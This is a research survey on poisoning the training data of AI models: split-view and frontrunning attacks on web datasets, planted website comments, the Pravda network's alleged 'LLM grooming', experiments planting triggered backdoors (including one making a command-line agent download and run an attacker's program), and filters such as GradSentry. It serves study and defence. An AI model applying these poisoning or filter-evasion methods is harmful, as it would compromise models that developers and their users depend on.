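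They also looked for signs that somebody had already tried the attack. In one dataset, they found a single domain with a new owner and changed pictures, but the owner was a speculator who was showing an advertisement in place of every picture. They also checked a few thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious there either.

### The cost of checking hashes

Split-view poisoning is easy to stop if the maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash of every picture and the trainer discards any download that doesn't match. An attacker has no practical way to make a different picture with the same hash.

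Hash checks also reject harmless changes, because websites constantly resize, crop and recompress their pictures, and any such change alters the hash. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million pictures. In 2023, 2.9 million of the pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Requiring a match would have discarded 1.8 million usable pictures, or 62% of those still online, even though the dataset had probably not been attacked.

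A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, would save most of this data. However, attackers can design poisoned pictures that keep the original's perceptual hash. A large developer may instead be able to store private copies of the pictures, but publishing them is harder because of copyright, privacy and storage costs.

Before the researchers contacted maintainers, only two of the 13 datasets in the comparison had published hashes of the pictures themselves. Both were old and fairly small collections of faces. The hashes did little good because only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection checked them. LAION's larger datasets had hashes of the addresses and captions, which don't protect the pictures.

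Six datasets added image hashes after the warning, and the researchers added an option to check them to the program that had made about three-quarters of the requests they recorded. But three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

The other attack, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning, targets datasets that copy a changing website at regular intervals. Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to crawl its live pages, but publishes a copy of the whole encyclopedia twice a month. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but any edit still on a page when the copying program reaches it stays in that copy permanently. The program works through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could predict when it will reach a page and edit that page shortly before.

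They estimated from records of past edits, without making any themselves, that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would prevent anyone from vandalising that many articles at once, so the figure is more useful as the chance, about one in 15, that a single well-timed edit gets into the copy. Across the other languages they examined, the estimate ranged from about 1% to 25%, with a median of 8%.

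Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism, so a malicious edit made at a random time would have about a 10% chance of being present when the article was copied. Wikipedia could also hold each copy for a day and add trusted editors' corrections before publishing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

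Both measures require little beyond accepting a slightly older copy. But they work only if an editor recognises the edit as malicious, and attackers can choose articles that few people watch or make changes that look correct.

### What a data record can prove

As well as a hash, a provenance record can include digital signatures that identify who approved a file, earlier versions of the file, a list of sources, and a log of every change to the data. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and their counterparts in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, describes how to combine these components.

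Suppose a developer collects a museum's photograph of a vase, hashes the file on arrival and signs the record. If an employee later crops the photograph, the cropped version becomes a new entry with that employee's signature, and the original remains. The entries form a ledger that people can add to, but nobody can change earlier entries without detection. Before each training run, a program checks that the database is intact and stops the run if it is not.

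This record would reveal whether an intruder had replaced the photograph after the developer collected it, or an employee had altered it without logging the change, but not whether the museum had misdated the vase or a forger had supplied the museum with the photograph. In either of the last two cases, the hashes would match and the signatures would be valid, because the file came from the museum's website and nobody had changed it since. The agencies acknowledge that content credentials, a kind of signed metadata for media files, likewise cannot establish whether the content is true.

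Provenance can still help against a dishonest source once somebody has exposed it. If a developer learns that a website has been publishing poison for a year, they can use a complete record to find every document from that site and every model trained on those documents. The record also makes a trained model easier to audit.

Signed records require trust in the people who keep them. A dishonest maintainer could give one customer a clean list of pictures and hashes and another a poisoned list. Carlini and colleagues suggest publishing these lists in a public log so that everyone can check that they received the same one. The authorities that issue security certificates for websites already publish their certificates this way.

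They have no comparable solution for general web crawls such as Common Crawl. Nobody has checked an original version of each page, so a hash can prove only that the page hasn't changed since the crawler saved it.

### Strangers' comments on honest websites

Even an accurate record of which website a page came from may not identify everyone who wrote it. A newspaper's page can include a stranger's comment, and the record will still list the newspaper as the source of the whole page. Graf and colleagues used this weakness in HalfLife, their method for estimating how much planted text reaches a training corpus.

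At their estimated success rate of 0.13%, about 190,000 attempts would be enough to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. The last three rows of the table show the separate filters that make up curation:

| Stage | Share that passes | Left from 190,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The page accepts comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Text extraction preserves the comment | 71.9% | 4,640 |
| The page passes general rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 1,340 |
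| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 255 |

Most of the 190,000 attempts would fail because the pages have nowhere to comment. The attacker would post only about 6,500 comments, which is not many for an automated program. Graf and colleagues give a cautious range of 100,000 to a million attempts.

The 3.4% may be too high. In a separate count of pages with comments, only 23% accepted them from people without an account. If the attacker could use only those, 250 documents would take more than 800,000 attempts. The researchers also couldn't detect server-side protections against automated posting. But the language filter rejects many pages because they aren't in English, so a comment on an English page has better odds.

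The planted comments got through curation 5.5% of the time, slightly less often than real ones, at 7.2%. Graf and colleagues also had a language model repeatedly rewrite comments using feedback from the filters, but the rewritten comments did not get through significantly more often, probably because the filters evaluate whole pages.

Some developers also use a language model to rephrase web pages as cleaner prose. In the researchers' tests, poison made of random characters survived rephrasing in about 1% of documents and a trigger phrase in 7%, but an ordinary claim that one company's products were better than another's survived in 65%. Rephrasing would therefore probably stop many of the backdoors that researchers have studied, but not propaganda written in normal sentences.

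The researchers also found that advertisements almost never reach the corpus. More than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl contained no text advertisements, because the crawler saves a page before its advertisements load. The researchers then tested 10,000 pages with a crawler that loads advertisements. Most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose content the crawler could not read as part of the page. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but none of it came from advertisers.

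Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments before extracting the text, or filter them separately. Developers could also give less weight to pages that accept comments without an account, or compare successive crawls and treat pages with newly added comments as riskier. Removing all comments would be simplest, but it would discard a lot of genuine conversation and advice.

### The Pravda network

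Propagandists may already be trying to influence language models. In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda in several languages, now usually called the Pravda network. Later investigations found that it had published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on building a language model for European languages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own articles.

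The American Sunlight Project, a research group, suspects that these articles are meant more for AI systems than for people. Its researchers call this "LLM grooming" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

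Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring method, for using questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had identified the claims as disinformation. They put 13 questions to four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland, four times in each country, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claims. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to Pravda sites, and only four of those used the links to support disinformation.

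Nearly all the links appeared in answers to very specific questions that closely matched Pravda articles and concerned topics with little mainstream coverage. Alyukov and colleagues attributed the links to data voids, topics on which reliable information is scarce. They argued that successful grooming would have produced links in answers to many kinds of questions.

That argument is not entirely convincing. Poison works best where it has little honest material to compete with, as the Nightshade experiments showed for uncommon concepts, so a groomed model might also go wrong mainly on obscure topics. A propagandist can create a data void by inventing an event that reputable journalists have no reason to cover, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some voids may be artificial. Their test also used only 13 distinct questions, all asked on one day in April 2025.

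More importantly, these results are weak evidence about the effect of training. All four chatbots could search the web, and a chatbot that links to an article probably found it by searching. To measure that effect, researchers would have to turn off web search and compare models trained with and without the articles. Alyukov and colleagues used the chatbots' ordinary web interfaces, so they could not do this.

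Later investigations have produced very different figures. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes a test by the German broadcaster NDR in which chatbots cited the network for only two of 30 questions. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by GDI, an organisation that assesses disinformation risk, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. GDI chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, so its figure doesn't measure how often people would encounter such claims in everyday use. GDI, too, attributes the problem to live retrieval.

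There is good evidence that chatbots sometimes retrieve Pravda articles when they can find little else, but no good evidence that the articles have changed any model's parameters. Retrieval is easier to fix, because a developer can immediately block a website from a chatbot's search results, whereas anything the model has learned in training stays there until the developer retrains or repairs it.

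The claims can also reach training data indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that X users attach to other people's posts. Developers generally trust Wikipedia, so a claim repeated there would pass a check on where the text came from.

### Blocking sources

TildeOpen's developers removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from their training data while the dispute was still unsettled, and filtered the remaining Russian-language material by topic. Blocking known domains costs very little, and losing a site that only republishes propaganda does little harm to the model.

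In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) had people label search results in several languages according to whether they supported Russian propaganda. A blocklist of known propaganda sites missed most of the pages that did, because many were on mainstream sites.

Classifiers that read the text could find some of these propaganda pages. The best language model in the study scored 0.73 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of propaganda pages a classifier finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. Classifiers trained specifically for the task scored only about 0.5. Smaller language models often mistook pages about a propaganda claim for pages that supported it, so a developer who filtered data with them would also discard journalism that debunked the claim.

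Blocking whole sources also removes a much larger share of the available text in some languages than in others. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured how much text from state media was in FineWeb, a large open collection of web pages for training language models. The share reached 17.8% for Uyghur. Governments publish state media mainly for human readers, and much of it may be accurate, so it isn't necessarily poison. But a developer who distrusts it has to choose between giving up more than a sixth of FineWeb's Uyghur text and letting one government have a large influence on the model. Graf and colleagues point out that deliberate attackers also need less text to fill a large share of the data in a language with little text on the web.

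### What the law and official guidance ask for

The EU's AI Act sets binding rules on training data for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Under Article 10, providers must manage the data properly, including how they collect it and where it comes from, and make it as free of errors as possible. Article 15(5) requires these systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change how they work. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

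These duties are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. Neither article specifies hashes or signed records, and a general-purpose language model is not automatically a high-risk system.

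The 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners is far more specific, but voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies adopted most of Carlini and colleagues' proposals. They want dataset maintainers to publish hashes and check regularly for changed content, and trainers to discard anything that doesn't match the hashes. They also suggest that organisations require suppliers to certify that datasets and models contain no known compromised data, though this wouldn't rule out poison that nobody has found yet.

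The agencies concede that general web crawls have no trusted curator and no original version to hash. They advise relying on consensus, for instance by accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This makes poisoning harder for an attacker with one site. It would do less against a network of 190 sites that publish the same material, unless the developer realised that they were connected.

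The agencies also call filtering malicious data a "best-effort endeavor" and say that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled datasets should not use them for now. If organisations followed this advice, mostly large developers would train on the open web, although smaller organisations could still use the finished models.

Some of the advice works better against crude attacks than careful ones. The agencies say that a gradual decline in a model's performance is more likely to result from ordinary changes in its input, and a sudden decline from an attack, but a backdoor may cause no decline at all.

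They also recommend adding clean data to dilute a small amount of poison, but this would not help against attacks that need only a fixed number of documents.

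## How much poison a language model needs, 2023–2026

Researchers used to measure the poison a language model needs as a percentage of its training data. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could write 0.1% of the pretraining corpus, and showed that this was enough to plant several kinds of backdoor. If attacks always needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. At 1,700 tokens per document, 0.1% is about 7,000 documents in a 12-billion-token corpus and about 7.6 million in a 13-trillion-token corpus.

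The evidence for a fixed percentage was weak, however. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of text. A fixed percentage was therefore also a fixed number of documents, and the experiments could not show which one mattered. In 2023, Wan and colleagues had reported a number instead, finding that 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model called T5 treat a chosen phrase as negative. They added the examples during instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

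### The 250-document experiments

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each combination.

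Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned into gibberish after a trigger. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of the results. They counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size when it used 250 documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

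Larger models generally learn more from each example, which could have cancelled out the dilution. The extra runs with the two smaller sizes isolate the effect of dilution because they changed the amount of clean data without changing the model. A fourfold increase in clean data made little difference.

A likely explanation is that the clean data contains no examples of the trigger. Adding more clean text makes the poisoned documents rarer but doesn't teach the model to respond to the trigger differently, so the model only has to see enough poisoned documents to learn the response.

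The researchers also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save computation, they took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its pretraining with 0.1% to 5% poison. The attack again had similar success rates on models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples. It was somewhat less effective when many of those examples were in the same training step, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour.

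Fine-tuning gave the widest range of dataset sizes. Here the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an existing chat model, comply with harmful requests. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required. For $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, the researchers fitted this formula to the attack success rate:

$$\text{ASR}(\beta,n)=0.86\;n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

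Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 14%, so the size of the dataset soon has little effect. By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples for an 80% success rate in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Other formulas might fit the results equally well, so this one is not a reliable guide to much larger datasets.

Training settings can matter more than the amount of clean data. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the model, and raising it to sixteen times its lowest setting cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

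The 250-document figure is therefore specific to one behaviour and one way of training. The experiments also used far less text than the largest corpora contain. If 250 documents are spread evenly through 260 billion tokens, the model trains on about a billion tokens of clean text between poisoned documents. With 13 trillion tokens, the gap would be 52 billion. Dilution could still matter at that scale if the model forgets part of the backdoor during each gap.

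### What survives post-training

An attacker usually wants a behaviour that still works in the finished assistant. Souly and colleagues did not put the gibberish backdoor through post-training. They did test the language-switching backdoor with at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining, which slowly weakened it by an amount that varied with how they had mixed the poison into the data.

They then fine-tuned the poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model on German questions with English answers, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. For the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the rate to below 30%. But these examples directly contradicted the backdoor, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no particular reason to include them.

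This study did not show that pretraining poison survives post-training, though Hu and colleagues cite it as evidence that it does. Their own experiments are better evidence. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens. About 500,000 poisoned documents made up 0.1% of those tokens. They then post-trained each model as a command-line agent, using only clean data.

The backdoor made the agent run a command that would download and execute a program of the attacker's choice. One trigger was text that could appear naturally in a user's request, such as a certain kind of file path. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt. The table shows average results after all post-training, with the range across three training runs in brackets.

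| Parameters | Ordinary trigger: at least one success in 32 | Ordinary trigger: success per attempt | Rare trigger: at least one success in 32 | Rare trigger: success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

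Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts works makes sense for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it overstates the backdoor's reliability. With the ordinary trigger, the largest agent ran the command in about half of its attempts. With the rare trigger, the successes must have been concentrated on a few prompts. If every attempt had had the same 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of prompts would have produced at least one success, instead of 10.5%.

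The backdoor was hard to notice in ordinary use. Without the trigger, poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. They scored about as well on standard tests as agents trained without poison, which never produced the command.

The post-training did little to remove the backdoor. With the ordinary trigger, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded at least once on 92.0% of prompts after training on example answers, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The rate had averaged only 30% before post-training, probably because the model had not yet learned the format of requests to an agent. A developer who tests only the pretrained model could therefore underestimate the danger.

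The results with less poison are much less certain. Hu and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter model at each lower rate, using the rare trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the agent ran the command at least once for 1.4% of prompts. With twenty times as many documents, the figure was only 0.8%, which suggests that chance differences between training runs were as large as the effect. The same agents never ran the command on these tasks without the trigger, so some trace of the backdoor had survived. But the attack rarely worked, even with ten times the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish.

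Zhang and colleagues had also found that whether a backdoor persisted depended on the behaviour it triggered. According to Souly and colleagues, the gibberish backdoor survived post-training in their experiments, but backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. One possible reason is that post-training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests, which are the kind of requests the second type of backdoor makes the model answer. It rarely includes anything that would correct a response to an unknown trigger.

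### Poison in more than one post-training stage

Preference training can remove a backdoor planted earlier in post-training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Preference training on clean data then reduced that rate almost to zero.

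They used two kinds of preference training. DPO trains the language model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers. PPO trains a separate reward model on those choices, then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores higher.

Poisoning both stages could restore the backdoor. In a test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, poisoning up to 4% of the refusals had no effect once clean DPO followed. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave 92.8% success, while poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave 100%. These last two attacks would require different numbers of poisoned examples because the percentages refer to different datasets, although Sanderson and colleagues describe them as having the same total budget.

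The PPO results are stronger evidence. Sanderson and colleagues report that poisoning either stage alone had almost no effect, but that poisoning 2% of the refusals and 5% of the preference pairs together worked on models larger than 1.7 billion parameters. The earlier backdoor had apparently become inactive but not disappeared completely. A clean DPO stage between the two poisoned stages largely prevented the later poison from reactivating it.

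A developer who tests each dataset separately could therefore conclude that both are harmless. But this attacker must gain access to two privately managed datasets, which is much harder than getting text into a web crawl.

### Why larger models kept more poison in one study and less in another

Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor became stronger as models grew, and suggested that frontier models could be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend when they trained models on the kind of poison that could arrive through website comments. Their poison had no trigger and recommended one company over a competitor in each of three pairs.

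They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and measured how often each model rated an answer favouring the attacker's company as more probable than the same answer with the company names swapped. With 0.1% poison, that rate rose by 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. After clean instruction tuning, the smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points (about 40%), the 709-million-parameter model kept 0.9 of 20.7 (about 4%), and the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0 (about 14%).

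The most obvious difference is the trigger. Clean chat training gives a model practice in answering ordinary questions. A larger model may learn more from that practice, so its general preference for one company could fade faster. The same training has little effect on a rule that applies only when a trigger appears, because the training data never includes the trigger.

The two studies also used different poison. Graf and colleagues sampled only 40 short passages for each pair of companies and repeated them thousands of times, whereas Hu and colleagues used documents on thousands of topics and in many styles. Varied poison may teach a model something more general than a few memorised sentences. Hu and colleagues also found that documents stating the rule in ordinary prose worked far better than sample conversations. With the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the success rates were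 92.7% for the documents and 3.2% for the conversations. Graf and colleagues' main experiments used question-and-answer transcripts, which are closer to the sample conversations. But a version without speaker labels lasted no better in their larger models, so the format cannot fully explain why the two studies' results differed.

The amount of training also differed between the studies. Graf and colleagues used about 40 tokens per parameter for every model size. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens, or 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Their smallest models were therefore trained on far more text for their size than the largest, which might have changed how they stored the poison or how easily they lost it.

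The different measures of success probably don't explain the disagreement. Counting 32 attempts as a success if at least one works exaggerates small effects, but Hu and colleagues' success rate per attempt also rose with model size. Their results for the smaller models varied widely between runs, and neither study tested models with more than 4 billion parameters. Planting both behaviours in the same set of models would be a better test than extending either trend to frontier models.

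### How poison affects general quality

Some poison is meant to make the whole model worse, and the amount needed for this follows different mathematics. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how poison affects a model's perplexity on clean text. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data mixed with examples that contained random characters or unexpected French. If $\epsilon$ is the poison rate and $\Delta$ the relative increase in perplexity, their results roughly followed a power law:

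$$\Delta\approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ determines how quickly the damage shrinks as poison becomes rarer. Reducing the poison rate a hundredfold reduces the damage ten-thousandfold if $a$ is 2, a hundredfold if $a$ is 1, and only tenfold if $a$ is 0.5.

Halder and colleagues proved that $a$ should normally be 2 if the loss is a sufficiently smooth function of the parameters and training on clean data has reached a well-defined minimum. The argument is easiest to follow for a model with one parameter $\theta$, whose best value on clean data is $\theta_0$. Let $g$ be the slope that the poison adds to the training loss at that point, $H$ the curvature of the clean training loss and $G$ the curvature of the loss on clean test data. For a small poison rate,

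$$\theta_\epsilon-\theta_0\approx-\epsilon\,\frac{g}{H},\qquad \Delta\approx\frac{G}{2}\,(\theta_\epsilon-\theta_0)^2=\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\frac{G\,g^2}{H^2}$$

The poison moves the parameter by an amount proportional to $\epsilon$. The test loss is flat at its minimum, so a small movement raises the loss in proportion to the square of the distance moved. Other smooth cases can produce other whole-number powers, but not fractional ones.

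The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so real training must break at least one of these assumptions. Halder and colleagues suggest that the cause is a combination of rare but important examples and parts of the model that learn too slowly to reach their best values before training ends. They calculated the exponent exactly in a simplified regression model. For one distribution of rare examples, it was 1 when data was plentiful compared with the number of parameters, and 0.5 when it was not.

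The connection to language models is still a hypothesis. The fitted exponent changed with model size and during training, so there is no single law for predicting the damage to a new model. A sum of linear and squared terms could also look like a fractional power over a narrow range of poison rates. But the proof does show that a developer can't predict the damage at a low poison rate from good behaviour at a high one without also knowing the exponent.

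### Which effects depend on count and which on rate

The evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters most is strongest for simple backdoors. Tests of backdoors that make a model produce gibberish covered pretraining on up to 260 billion tokens. Tests of backdoors that make it switch languages or comply with harmful requests covered fine-tuning datasets whose sizes differed by a factor of 100. In all these cases, the clean data contained little about the trigger.

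Count may also matter for an implanted preference, at least before instruction tuning. Graf and colleagues report their poison as a rate, but multiplying it by the size of each dataset gives the approximate number of poisoned tokens:

| Parameters | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Increase in preference before instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
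| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar numbers of poisoned tokens had similar effects, even when the poisoning rate was ten times lower. Model size and dataset size grew together, so this comparison cannot rule out that larger models learned more from each token. The result might also differ for a subject that comes up constantly in clean text, because the poison would have to outweigh the genuine text, as Nightshade's pictures had to outweigh genuine ones.

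A model's general quality should depend on the poison rate, because clean and poisoned examples adjust the same parameters and the model settles between them. This conclusion is mainly theoretical. Halder and colleagues kept the training budget fixed for each model size, so changing the poison rate also changed the number of poisoned examples.

Nobody yet knows whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters more for agents that have gone through full post-training. Hu and colleagues used a corpus of the same size throughout, so 2,500 poisoned documents always meant a rate of 0.0005%. Sanderson and colleagues varied the share of poison but not the size of the datasets. The missing experiment would put the same number of poisoned documents into pretraining corpora of different sizes, then give every model the same clean post-training.

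## Filtering language-model training data, and poison that filters miss, 2025–2026

A filter can miss some poisoned documents and still protect a model, as long as too few remain for the attack to work. In the experiments that planted a gibberish backdoor with 250 documents, 100 were not enough, so a filter that removed 60% of the 250 would have stopped the attack. To leave only 100, a filter would have to remove 96% of the poisoned documents if the attacker wrote 2,500, and 99.6% if the attacker wrote 25,000.

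### The arithmetic of rare poison

Suppose a corpus contains 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter flags 99% of the poisoned documents (its recall) and 0.1% of the clean ones (its false positive rate). The filter would flag about 248 poisoned documents and 260,000 clean ones, so fewer than one in 1,000 flagged documents would be poisoned.

A developer who deletes everything the filter flags loses only 0.1% of the corpus, which hardly matters unless the losses fall mostly on one language or subject. But to find out whether anyone attacked the corpus, and who did, the developer needs people to read the flagged documents, which would take nearly 22,000 hours at five minutes each. A developer who only deletes the documents could therefore stop an attack without learning about it.

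To get 250 documents past this filter, an attacker would need to place 25,000 in the corpus. At the success rate estimated earlier for website comments, that would take about 19 million attempts instead of 190,000. But this assumes the filter is equally likely to catch any poisoned document, which would not be true if the attacker designed the documents to evade it.

The assumed false positive rate is also optimistic. Several of the filters described below discard around 5% of clean data in some tests, which would be 13 million documents in this corpus.

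Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for people to check more of what a filter flags, but very few poisoned examples may be needed to change a model's behaviour. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned 12 openly available models on the combined set. The poison, which had no trigger, taught the model to include a chosen word, such as the name of a country, in its answers to one kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title.

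In the attack's most effective configuration, 11 of the 12 models included the word more than 70% of the time. The average over all models and configurations was 39%. The word appeared in only about 0.5% of answers to other tasks, and the models' scores on standard tests changed by about one percentage point.

One language model had written each poisoned answer in these examples, another had rated how natural it looked, and the researchers had kept the best of up to three attempts. This process costs an attacker very little when the attack needs only 10 examples.

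### What the filters look for

Developers already use quality classifiers on web text to score how closely a document resembles writing they consider good. These classifiers remove a lot of spam and garbled text, but they can miss poison in well-written prose or in a comment under a good article.

A word-frequency test compares how often each word appears in the suspect data and in a reference collection, then flags examples containing words that are unusually common in the suspect data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried this on a published backdoor dataset with an invented word as its trigger. The test found every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. But it found none of the poison in a dataset about Israeli dishes, which came from an earlier study of how narrow training can change a model's behaviour more broadly.

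Developers can also use a language model to judge the examples. In the basic version that Draganov and colleagues tested, the judge first looked for suspicious themes in 1,000 examples, then removed every example that matched one. It flagged all the examples with the invented word, but also 6% of the others and 7.8% of a clean dataset. A judge given a full description of the attack found all the poison in the dataset about dishes, with no false positives. This suggests that language models are good at recognising attacks described to them, which helps mainly against attacks that researchers have already published.

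### GradSentry and spectral entropy

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assesses each training example by its gradient, which measures how training on the example would change the model, rather than by what the example says. It uses only the gradient for the model's last layer, which turns the model's internal representation of the text so far into a score for every possible next token. This gradient is a large table of numbers, or matrix.

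Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple, independent patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. If one singular value is much larger than the rest, the example pulls the layer mostly in one direction. If many are of similar size, it pulls in many directions at once. Spectral entropy measures how evenly the strength is spread. The method works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of one example's loss for the last layer, without updating the model.
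2. Keep one-eighth of the rows and one-eighth of the columns, to save computation.
3. Find the 16 largest singular values, $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_{16}$.
4. Divide each by their total, which gives shares $p_1$ to $p_{16}$ that add up to 1.
5. Calculate the normalised entropy:

$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\log p_j$$

6. Repeat for every example, then look for two peaks in the distribution of scores. Put the cut-off at the lowest point between them, or at about 0.7 if there are no clear peaks, and discard every example above it.

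If all 16 singular values are equal, $\bar H$ is 1. If eight are equal and the rest are zero, it is 0.75. If the largest is 85% of the total and the other 15 are 1% each, $\bar H$ is about 0.30.

Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples had higher entropy. They suggest this is because a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned one has to teach it a new response to the trigger as well as the ordinary task.

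To test the GradSentry filter, researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on four sets of questions and answers with 10% poison, using four kinds of trigger. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the attack success rate fell to zero from between 50% and 99.5%. It also found an average of 100% of the poisoned examples at every poison rate tested from 1% to 90%. Two earlier filters that sort examples into clusters did badly when more than half the data was poisoned, because the poison was then the larger cluster.

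False positives depended heavily on the dataset. On WebQA, a set of questions from web searches, 42–46% of the examples that GradSentry flagged were clean. When the data contained no poison, GradSentry discarded about 11% of WebQA but less than 1% of each of the other three datasets.

A more serious limitation is that every attack ended the answer with the same invitation to click on a link, which may have made the poison unusually easy to detect. The last layer's gradient is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each token the model is trained to predict. If training covers only the answers, the gradient for a three-token answer has at most three non-zero singular values, and its entropy cannot exceed 0.40. Adding a sentence to a short answer raises that limit even if the sentence is harmless, so GradSentry might partly be detecting longer answers.

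Zhao and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that added ordinary sentences to the questions and put part of the correct answer before the malicious ending. GradSentry still found all the poison. They acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who searches directly for low-entropy poison. The experiments also don't show how well GradSentry would work against an attack like PoisonForge, where the poisoned answer is a normal poem with an extra word.

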